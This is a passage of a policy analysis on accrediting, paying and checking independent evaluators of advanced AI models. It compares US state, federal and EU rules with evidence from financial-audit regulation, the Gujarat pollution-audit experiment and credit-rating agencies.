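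Neither was law as of October. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER AI Act will lapse unless it passes before then. If Congress passes a similar law, it could replace the Illinois audit, because the Illinois Act lets developers comply through an equivalent federal regime that includes independent audits at least as strict.

The Great American draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Evaluators have good reason to want this, because one large claim could bankrupt a small non-profit. But it would weaken the financial incentive to work carefully. The evaluator in the earlier example saves $200,000 by working carelessly and, with a 2.5% chance of exposure, expects to lose only $75,000 of future business. If exposure also brought a $10 million lawsuit, the expected loss would rise to $325,000, more than the evaluator saves. Since careless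 work is usually not wilful misconduct, immunity would bring the expected loss back to $75,000.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a narrower alternative, which would protect auditors who act in good faith only if they also follow established best practices. This would keep the incentive to be careful, but someone would first have to establish those practices.

### Europe's "adequately qualified" evaluators

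The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories agree to have "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models that could pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

An evaluator qualifies if it has significant expertise in the type of risk being evaluated, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect any confidential information it needs. These criteria are more precise than the Illinois Act's because they require experience in testing models and expertise in the specific type of risk. A firm with expertise in cyberattacks would not automatically qualify to test models for biological weapons risks.

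MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a research group's summary of AI policy news, reports that signatories must ensure that qualified evaluators get adequate access, information and time. The word "adequate" is open to dispute, but an evaluator offered four days with the public version of a model could at least cite this commitment.

A signatory can proceed without an outside evaluator if, for the risk in question, the model is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier model whose risks were acceptable. It can also proceed if it looked for an evaluator early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

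The second exception is reasonable in a field with so few evaluators, but it could reward developers for offering poor terms. Suppose three organisations are qualified and each has a 60% chance of declining the job because it is busy or dislikes the contract. The chance that all three decline is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. With ten qualified organisations, it would be below 1%. A developer that allowed evaluators to publish very little would raise the chance of refusal, and could then proceed alone after a search that looked genuine.

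The developer also judges whether an evaluator is qualified. It must explain its choice to the EU's AI Office, which is more than Illinois requires, and must justify any decision to go without an evaluator. But these explanations go into a report for the regulator, so buyers and the public may see only a summary.

### What "competence" leaves undefined

An audit of the same developer under the Illinois Act could be quick or very thorough:

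| What the developer must do | A quick audit could check | A thorough audit could check |
|---|---|---|
| Follow its plan for protecting unreleased models | Whether staff follow the written security procedures | Whether skilled attackers can get in anyway |
| Follow its plan for assessing dangerous capabilities | Whether it ran the tests it had promised | Whether those tests would detect the capability |
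| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Whether public statements match internal documents | Whether the auditor's own tests support the statements |

An experienced accounting firm could do the quick audit in the middle column. The thorough audit in the right-hand column requires professional hackers, people who can get the best performance out of a model, and probably biology specialists. Both audits might satisfy the Act, since it refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and few of these exist for testing advanced AI. A firm could therefore be competent to do the quick audit but not the thorough one.

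The January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues would deal with much of this. They recommend an accreditation programme for auditors of the most advanced AI, with tiered certifications, endorsements for particular specialties and ways to hold auditors to account. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing.

The programme would serve their four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4. They recommend AAL-1, the highest level reached today, as the starting point for advanced AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, where the auditor also looks at the company as a whole. At AAL-4, which is not yet feasible, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

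Tiers and specialties would show what an auditor is competent to do. For example, a firm might hold an endorsement in information security that covers AAL-2 work, but only a basic certification in testing for biological risks. A buyer could then see that the firm was qualified for the work in the first row of the table but needed a partner for the second. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to fill such gaps by subcontracting or forming consortia.

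To hold auditors accountable, they propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the non-profit board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good audits and auditors are. Those assessments might be more useful than accreditation, because an accredited auditor can still do a bad job.

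The proposal also raises potential conflicts of interest. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably be among the first to seek accreditation. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, has evaluated one of Google's models, and it accepts free use of leading AI companies' models, though no cash from them. These conflicts are a good reason for people outside this group to help write the tests, but they don't make tiers or specialties a bad idea.

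Even a good accreditation programme would take time to set up. Until then, Illinois could make its test more informative by requiring each audit report to state which evidence the auditor gathered itself, which claims it took on trust, and what relevant work each team member had done before. Readers could then tell whether the auditor had examined the risks or only the paperwork, without anyone first having to agree on the correct methods.

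### Which rules replace reputation

The laws change two different things: who judges the evaluator and whether the developer can avoid an evaluation altogether.

| Rules | Does a public body judge evaluators first? | Must developers undergo an evaluation? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, every year | Audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Yes | No | Criteria due by 2028 |
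| California AB 1405 | No, it only registers them | No | Register due by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Yes, for up to five | No | Pilot enacted |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Yes | Yes, twice a year | Introduced in Congress |
| Great American AI Act | Yes | The draft outlines audits twice a year | Discussion draft |
| EU Code of Practice | No, the developer does | Signatories must, with two exceptions | In use |

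AB 1405 mainly records auditors' reputations by collecting in one register the claims they already make. It also sets minimum rules of conduct and lets the state remove auditors that break them. Buyers will still have to ask others which registered auditor is best.

SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot could replace reputation as a guide to an auditor's quality, at least for buyers who trust the state's judgement. How well they do so depends on criteria that California has yet to write. If the agency accepts CVs and a description of methods, designation will mostly confirm that an applicant already had a good reputation. Requiring applicants to find faults in a real system would give buyers information they couldn't easily get otherwise.

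Access for Illinois's yearly audit is largely no longer voluntary, because a developer that refuses every auditor breaks the law. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so auditors are still under pressure to stay on good terms with it. The EU Code has a similar weakness, and its promises of access bind only the developers that sign it.

Only the federal proposals would clearly do both, and their effect would still depend heavily on who picks the IVO. If a developer can choose the most lenient of ten licensed organisations, licensing sets a minimum standard but doesn't stop evaluator shopping. According to MINT, Brundage has raised the idea that companies "can pay but not select", which would address this more directly, but none of the three state laws adopts it.

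### Capture, cost and too few qualified people

The people best placed to write official criteria often stand to gain from them. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, as the source of the bill. That version would have created a separate state commission, but the final law instead requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These companies may watch each other closely, but they also share an interest in audits that are cheap and easy to pass.

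Official approval can even make a weak check more harmful. *Key Institutional Considerations* gives the example of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government had designated them, investors relied on their ratings, and the banks that paid them could go to another agency if they disliked a rating. A similar designation for a lenient AI evaluator might persuade buyers to stop asking questions. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the paper, has a company that sells AI evaluations, but the warning applies equally to companies like hers.

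Developers covered by the Illinois Act can easily afford an audit. One at the lowest assurance level might cost $300,000 to $600,000, or 0.06% to 0.12% of the minimum revenue at which the Act applies. The maximum fine for a first violation is about the price of a more thorough AAL-2 audit, so the fine alone gives developers little reason to pay for that audit.

Small evaluators may find the costs much harder to bear. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (August 2025) gave an official estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law lets the agency charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors shared a $5 million bill equally, each would pay $50,000 a year, while 500 auditors would pay $10,000 each. The state could set lower fees or scale them by revenue,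 which would stop the register from favouring large firms.

The shortage of people is probably the most serious constraint. If ten developers each needed a team of ten for six months, the work would take 50 person-years, a sixth of what 300 full-time specialists can do in a year. Repeating those assessments every six months, as the FRONTIER AI Act might require, would double the share to a third. Those specialists also do the voluntary evaluations and research that improve the methods, so compulsory audits could leave less time for both.

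Strict independence rules would further reduce the supply of qualified evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that the pool overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors, and warns of a "monoculture" in which everyone shares the same assumptions about risk. If a regulator lowered its standards to approve more evaluators, its approval would mean less. Regulators would do better to begin with a few kinds of audit that enough people can already do well, such as information security, and add others as more people train.

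## Financial auditing: what disclosure of auditors has changed

It is too early to know whether the disclosures required by the new AI laws will improve audits, but company auditing offers some evidence. American auditors of listed companies have had a public inspector since the early 2000s, and since 2017 they have had to name the partner in charge of each audit. In 2024 their regulator tried to make them publish figures on training, experience and workload. That rule never took effect, but the debate over it covered many of the issues that disclosing AI evaluators' training would raise.

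### Arthur Andersen and the inspectors

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when Enron, an energy company it audited, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In theory, Andersen had a strong reason to audit Enron carefully, because its reputation was worth far more than any single client. But the whole firm shared that reputation, and the partners who ran the Enron audit depended heavily on Enron. Enron also paid Andersen more for consulting and other services than for the audit. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

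Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed each other. The PCAOB sets auditing standards, disciplines auditors and inspects their work. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms usually every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and read the working papers, which record what the auditors checked. The PCAOB publishes the faults they find without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

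Inspectors can catch a careless audit even if the client never gets into trouble. Such audits rarely come to light when reputation is the only check. In the earlier example, a careless AI evaluator had only a 2.5% chance of exposure. If an inspector also examined one audit in ten and recognised careless work half the time, that chance would rise to about 7.4%. With $3 million of future business at stake, the expected loss would be about $221,000, more than the $200,000 the evaluator saved by being careless.

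### Naming the partner in charge

Inspections put pressure on firms, but a few individuals make the main decisions in any audit. Several countries therefore make the lead partner's name public. Supporters argue that partners will take more care if people can trace a bad audit to them, and that investors can then look up a partner's record.

Britain began requiring lead partners to sign audit reports in 2009. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that audits seemed to improve in the first year. Companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold, auditors objected to some part of the accounts more often, and abnormal accruals fell. Accruals are accounting entries for money that a company has earned or owes but has not yet received or paid. They require judgement, so unusually large ones can be a sign that managers are manipulating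 the results. Audit fees also rose after the change. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, found that British financial analysts had better information after the change, partly because of better audits.

Under the weaker American rule, audit firms had to name the partner on a separate form from 31 January 2017, and could file it with the PCAOB up to 35 days after the audit report first appeared in an official filing. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, first compared the same companies before and after the change. Audits seemed better on two of the three main measures and worse on the third, and fees were higher. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, also found better audits and higher fees in the first year.

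A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the rule from the effects of anything else that changed in 2017. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group that the rule should not have affected. Their comparison groups included large companies that had already identified their audit partner at shareholder meetings, and companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule began.

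With this method, most of the apparent improvement disappeared. Eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no clear effect. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their accounts faster. If the nine measures were unrelated and the rule had no effect, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level. But this result appeared against both comparison groups, so it may be real. Fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already named their partner, but not relative to the other group.

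The study could have missed a modest improvement. The plausible range for the change in abnormal accruals ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. The comparable British estimate was a fall of 0.041, so an effect as large as Britain's looks unlikely, but one almost half as large is possible.

Chan Li worked on both studies, so the contrast probably doesn't come from separate teams using different approaches. Cunningham and colleagues suggest two other explanations. British partners sign the audit report, which may make them feel more responsible than being named on a form that few people read. American partners faced more lawsuits and closer oversight than British ones, so they may already have been about as careful as being named could make them.

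Evidence from the Netherlands complicates both explanations. Dutch partners also had to sign the report, in a legal environment similar to Britain's, but *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) detected no substantial change in audit quality. The British improvement may be partly due to its timing, just after the financial crisis, although Carcello and Li did compare British companies with similar ones in other countries.

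Naming auditors can also make them more cautious without making them more accurate. A going-concern warning is an auditor's statement that a company may not survive, usually over the next year. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) reported that American auditors issued more of these warnings after the rule, and that more of them were false alarms. The rule may not have caused all of this, because a new accounting standard on going-concern warnings took effect at about the same time. Cunningham and colleagues chose not to study the warnings for that reason.

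It is unclear how much investors use the names. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early studies found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared. But PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) counted more than 333,000 searches of its database of partners and firms in 2023, though a search doesn't show that anyone made a better decision.

Audit partners' names probably become more useful as the partners build up a record, because investors can then connect a name with known mistakes. In an experiment by Tamara Lambert and colleagues, which Cunningham's team cites, people were less willing to invest in a company if its audit partner had another client that had restated its accounts. A restatement corrects accounts a company has already published, and often means the auditor missed something.

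### What published inspections changed

The evidence for inspections is stronger, and some of the best comes from outside the United States. The PCAOB also oversees foreign firms that audit companies listed in America, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. The PCAOB notes that a 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign firms open to inspection did better on measures of audit quality than those that weren't. Countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways too, so this evidence isn't as good as an experiment.

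Inspections also seem to affect which auditor companies choose. In 2017, Daniel Aobdia and Nemit Shroff found that inspected foreign auditors gained market share after the PCAOB published their inspection reports, and gained more if the report listed fewer faults. A company that only wanted a lenient auditor would have no reason to prefer one with a good report, so these companies presumably wanted investors to believe their accounts. An AI developer may also prefer an evaluator with a good record if its customers or insurers start to ask about that record.

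Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after the PCAOB began inspecting their auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

Not every study finds that inspections make auditors work harder. *Essays on audit effort and pricing*, a doctoral thesis on the British market, found no evidence that auditors put more effort into clients in sectors the regulator had prioritised for inspection. The thesis could have missed an effect, because it measured effort indirectly, partly through fees, and because being in a priority sector may raise a client's chance of inspection only slightly.

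Inspections work less well if a firm knows which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, so it could improve only those files. *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* (2023) points out that KPMG withheld the names of the partners involved in the scandal. When a KPMG client got a new partner, investors couldn't tell whether the previous one had lost their job over the scandal or had left through normal rotation.

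### The rule on training, experience and workload

In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule that would have made firms that audited at least one of the larger listed companies publish measures in eight areas. Firms would have reported most measures both for the whole firm and for each audit of such a company. The PCAOB also reviewed the research on each measure, though little of that research used the exact figures that firms would have published.

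| Area | What firms would have reported | What the research suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Senior involvement | Partners' and managers' share of the audit hours | Limited, but mostly positive |
| Workload | Partners' and managers' average weekly hours | Very long weeks often went with worse audits |
| Training | Average training hours per person each year | Mixed, with better evidence for specialised training |
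| Experience | Average years at accounting firms | Mixed |
| Industry experience | Average years working in the client's industry | Mostly positive, but sensitive to the method |
| Retention | How many partners and managers stayed | High turnover often went with worse audits |
| Timing | Share of the work done before the client's year-end | Early work went with better audits |
| Restatements | Corrections to clients' accounts over three years | The most widely accepted sign of a poor audit |

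The PCAOB argued that investors can't observe an audit and that firms lack an incentive to publish comparable information about it. Many large firms already published some figures, but they used different definitions and could stop at any time. Their reports also rarely covered individual audits, which investors said mattered most to them. One investor group told the PCAOB that auditors who didn't want to be chosen on price alone would have to show what else they offered.

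The PCAOB calculated that if better audits lowered companies' cost of raising money by a hundredth of a percentage point, the benefit would be at least $99 billion. But it admitted that it knew of no research showing how much the rule would improve companies' accounts. The $99 billion therefore illustrates why small improvements matter, but is not an estimate of what this rule would have achieved.

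Much of the opposition came from the accounting profession. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2025), an industry group, told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve the PCAOB's rules, that approving this one would not be in the public interest. It also criticised the economic analysis and the process. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said that members of audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's auditor, had indicated they did not want or need the figures. These groups represent the firms that would have had to report and the companies that might have paid higher fees, but they may still be right about whether anyone would use the information.

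Some smaller firms might have dropped their larger clients to avoid reporting. About 71% of the affected firms had three or fewer of these clients, and 41% had only one. According to Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB will require firms to share a new set of metrics*, the main American accountants' association warned of reduced competition. The PCAOB accepted that some firms might leave this part of the market, but thought weaker firms might be disproportionately likely to do so.

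Before adopting the rule, the PCAOB made some concessions, dropping four of the areas it had proposed in April 2024, including firms' internal quality ratings and the results of their own monitoring. It also added training hours, partly because firms already counted them. The final list was therefore cheaper to produce, but it left out two of the most direct measures of how well auditors did their work.

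No firm ever had to publish the figures, because the PCAOB withdrew the rule, along with a related one, on 11 February 2025 (SEC, *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting*, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025) reported that the PCAOB had talked to the SEC, whose outlook had changed greatly under the Trump administration, and wanted the SEC's support for any final version. Both rules stayed on the PCAOB's agenda at the time. The accountants' association called the withdrawal "the right one" (Journal of Accountancy, *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules requiring extensive firm and engagement metrics*). We can learn about the politics of the rule from its withdrawal, but not whether the measures would have worked.

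### Do training hours predict better audits?

Training hours seem to predict audit quality to some extent. The most relevant evidence comes from South Korea, where audit firms publish their average training hours. Jo and colleagues studied 12,884 annual observations of audited companies between 2017 and 2020 and found that more training was associated with better audits. The link was stronger for auditors outside the four largest firms, especially those that did not specialise in the client's industry. Perhaps the largest firms already train their staff enough that a few more hours make little difference.

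Older American evidence points the same way. *Quality review, continuing professional education, experience and substandard performance* (1998) compared Texas accountants who had broken competency standards with a random sample of their peers. The offenders had significantly fewer hours of relevant training. But careless accountants may skip courses, so more training might not have made them more careful.

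The studies in the PCAOB's review suggest that the subject of auditors' training matters. In Norway, partners with more training hours put more effort into audits and judged more accurately whether clients would survive. A Spanish study linked better audits only to partners' specialised knowledge, which it measured by their experience in an industry. Two experiments also found more benefit from specialised training than from general knowledge.

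The PCAOB's proposed figure would have hidden this difference. It was the average number of training hours per person, and it counted mainly hours that earned credit towards an accounting licence. For example, two audit teams of five could both report an average of 48 hours. In one, everyone might do 48 hours of training on the client's industry. In the other, a trainee might do 200 hours to qualify as an accountant, while the other four do ten hours each of general refresher courses.

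The figure would also have left out what auditors learn by working beside experienced colleagues. CFO Brew's *Is the accounting shortage behind the drop in audit quality* (2024) describes a PCAOB study in which auditors generally thought people learned professional scepticism best through observation, and some respondents worried that remote work was weakening it. A firm could therefore have replaced supervised work with online courses and reported an improvement in the figure.

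Firms could also record training that taught people nothing. In 2019, the SEC found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training exams, and that some had lowered the pass mark enough to pass with less than 25% of answers correct. Readers could not have detected this from training hours alone.

The PCAOB acknowledged the risk and cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to aim for it. It expected inspections and comparisons between firms to limit manipulation. It also hoped that publishing some measures would discourage firms from manipulating others. For example, a firm that cut its managers' workload by giving more work to junior staff would have to report less involvement by senior staff. This is a good argument for publishing several measures together, but none of the other measures would have shown whether a training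 course was any good. The Korean results suggest that published training hours can remain somewhat informative, at least where firms don't compete hard on them.

Punishing audit firms for cheating on exams may improve audits more than counting their hours. Guo's *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement against audit firms' exam cheating scandals* found that after regulators acted, the auditors involved put in more effort and reported more problems with clients' internal financial controls. Many of these warnings seem to have been justified, because the clients later restated their accounts.

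### Which lessons carry over to AI

Disclosure helps accountants' clients and investors partly because they can combine it with other information. AI evaluation has much less of this:

| What company auditing has | How it makes disclosure more useful | The position in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Readers know what the auditor should have checked | Few standards exist |
| Licensed individuals | Readers can check a named person's qualifications and disciplinary record | There is no general licence |
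| Compulsory access | Readers can assume the auditor saw the company's books | Mostly voluntary until the Illinois audits start in 2028 |
| Legal liability | Investors can sue over a careless audit | Largely untested |
| Restatements | Researchers can link later errors to earlier audits | There is no equivalent |

Naming lead evaluators would have few downsides, except where it puts them at risk, but the accounting evidence gives little reason to expect much benefit at first. It could still help more in AI than it did in American accounting, because AI evaluators don't face regular inspections or frequent lawsuits, so being named might change their behaviour more. The possible increase in false alarms also matters less where evaluators are under pressure to avoid criticising developers, though people would learn to ignore warnings if too many were false.

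Inspections are probably the most promising of the three for AI, because inspectors can judge how an evaluator worked without waiting for a disaster. They could read its records, check whether the tests supported the conclusions, and publish what they found. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could do this. It would need access to evaluators' files, which often contain developers' secrets, so contracts or laws would have to allow this access. It should also choose at random which evaluations to inspect and keep the choice secret, given what happened at KPMG.

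Training hours would be a poor measure to copy, because AI evaluators have no licence that defines what counts as training. Some other auditing measures would transfer better. An evaluator could report how many hours its team spent on an evaluation, how much of that time came from people who had tested similar systems, and how much of the work it finished before the developer decided to release the model. These figures should cover the team that did the work, since an organisation's average is a poor guide to six people working inside a developer.

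Restatements would be the hardest to reproduce. Among the companies Cunningham and colleagues studied, an average of 786 days passed between the start of the period with the error and the announcement of the restatement. Most AI developers would have replaced their models several times by then. A public body could keep copies of some audited models, retest them a year later with better methods, and publish any serious dangers the first evaluator had missed. This would cost money and require developers' co-operation or a legal duty, but it would give evaluators a record that people could check.

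## Pooled pay and blind testing of auditors: the Gujarat experiment and proposals for AI

Companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors, whatever those auditors have to disclose. In an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, a third party instead picked the auditors, paid them and checked their work, and their reports became much more accurate. Some evaluation specialists now want a similar system for AI.

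### Qualified auditors, false reports

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The rules for auditors were stricter than any that AI evaluators face today. Each team needed four people with relevant science or engineering degrees, at least two of them with a year's experience. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could decertify auditors that filed false reports.

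Even so, regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put 233 of them under a new system for two years. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

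- Assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Pay: a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Checks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Accuracy bonuses, in the second year only: the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

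Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, which let them compare the two groups:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings that auditors wrongly put within the legal limit | 29 in 100 | About 5 in 100 |
| Average gap between reported and re-measured pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | About 0.09 too low |
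| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that were just under the limit when re-measured | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the re-measured readings exceeded it. The new system removed most, but not all, of the false reporting.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system. The firm's qualifications and training were presumably much the same at both, so a reader trying to tell its good reports from its bad ones would have needed other information, such as who had chosen and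 paid the firm. This is fairly strong evidence for putting selection and pay ahead of training on an audit card.

### Honest reports and cleaner factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, gives the reduction as 28%. The size of this reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

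Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Gujarat's regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so an honest report was unlikely to bring a moderately dirty plant a severe penalty. AI developers may respond the same way. If nobody delays a release or refuses to buy a model because of a bad evaluation, more accurate evaluations will have little effect on safety.

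Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They warned that these figures depend on several strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much each of the four parts contributed, because every plant under the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test them separately.

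Reported pollution at these plants had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest, unless something else changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that checks also helped. Audit firms that inspectors had recently checked became more accurate at plants under the old system too, perhaps because they thought checks might happen there. Extra income alone probably does not explain the greater honesty, since a firm working under both systems had the extra money but reported more honestly only where the rules had changed.

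Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, a factory can still bribe an auditor paid from the pool. If factories choose their auditors, those known for leniency still win clients, even with some checks. If the fee is too low, a randomly assigned auditor can't afford to take the measurements. This reasoning is plausible, and it implies that the Gujarat experiment offers little support for an AI fund that only pools the money.

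After the experiment, in 2015, Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, so that neither auditors nor officials can decide who audits a particular plant. India's national Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment, although Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* says the rules' success will depend partly on auditors' capacity, independence and funding. It is unclear whether the experiment's gains have lasted. Duflo and colleagues warned that the people checking the audits might eventually collude with the auditors.

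### Why reputation failed in credit ratings

The credit-rating agencies had well-known names to protect before 2008, but banks could still shop among them for the best grade on their mortgage securities. Each agency therefore had reason to seem accurate to investors and generous to the banks that hired it. Suppose an agency would lose $5 million in fees this year by refusing top grades to weak securities, while granting them would carry a 5% chance this year of a crash that costs it $50 million in lost trust. The expected cost of leniency is $2.5 million, so leniency is more profitable. Strictness also does little to protect investors if the banks take their business to a more generous rival.

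Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support this account. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored ratings of complex debt securities was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. As in Gujarat, people in the same organisation reached different answers under different incentives. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

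Incentives were only one of the rating agencies' problems. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* notes that agencies gave new kinds of securities high grades because the securities made sense on paper, given how earlier mortgages had performed. An agency that a neutral body had chosen and paid could have made the same mistake with the same data.

Later reforms did not change the basic arrangement. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge upfront. This made it harder for a bank to withhold payment over a low rating, but the agency still wanted the bank's next job. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted what else agencies could sell to the companies they rated. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to complex securities, but the final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC did not adopt it.

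The reforms may also have made agencies more cautious without making them more accurate. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found in 2015 that, after Dodd-Frank, corporate bond ratings were lower and gave more false warnings, with no sign that they had become more informative.

### A compulsory fund for AI evaluations

In November 2026, Uma Kalkar, Rumman Chowdhury, Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters proposed a fund for AI in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. A law would make developers pay into it in advance. An oversight body would decide which evaluators were qualified for each kind of work, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. Each job would work roughly like this:

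1. Qualified evaluators submit plans that set out the question, their methods and the evidence they need.
2. A committee rejects technically weak plans and compares the cost of the rest. Developers and the evaluators who are bidding have no vote.
3. The developer can object if the chosen evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a necessary qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
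4. The administrator pays the evaluator at agreed milestones, whatever it finds.

Some industries already have to pay for their own scrutiny. American drug companies, for example, have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992.

The plan differs from Gujarat's in two important ways. First, a committee would choose evaluators by judgement instead of drawing lots. This makes sense when one job needs a biologist and another a hacker, but it gives evaluators a reason to please the committee. That is an improvement only if the committee cares about accuracy, so Kalkar and colleagues want it to consider how well each evaluator's past work did in quality reviews.

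Second, the plan has no accuracy bonus. A careful evaluator and a careless one would earn the same if both followed their plans, although the careless one might lose future work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rules out any payment "contingent on the evaluator's findings", which is sensible when the payer is a developer who could reward favourable findings. A fund could still pay a bonus for correct answers on test cases, because the bonus would not depend on whether the answers were favourable.

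All four authors work for organisations in the evaluation business, and a compulsory fund would create more paid work for such organisations. Schwartz and Waters also organise a project that develops testing methods, and the fund would give grants for reusable methods. These interests are a good reason for other people to set the fund's size and rules.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), an earlier and less demanding proposal, suggested that leading developers pool perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company at the time. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none worked with one company for too long. Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to help start the fund. Setting it up this way would be quicker than passing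 a law, but a developer that disliked its assessors could stop contributing.

Neither fund would remove every tie between evaluators and developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that many evaluation organisations share funders and staff with each other and with the industry. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. If a fund assigned those two organisations to check each other, readers might reasonably want a third organisation to check them as well.

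*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also describes an evaluator who softens a report in the hope of getting a job at the company and an invitation to come back. Under a compulsory fund, the company would no longer control the invitation, but it could still offer the job, so the fund would also need a cooling-off rule.

### Checking evaluators, methods and finished work

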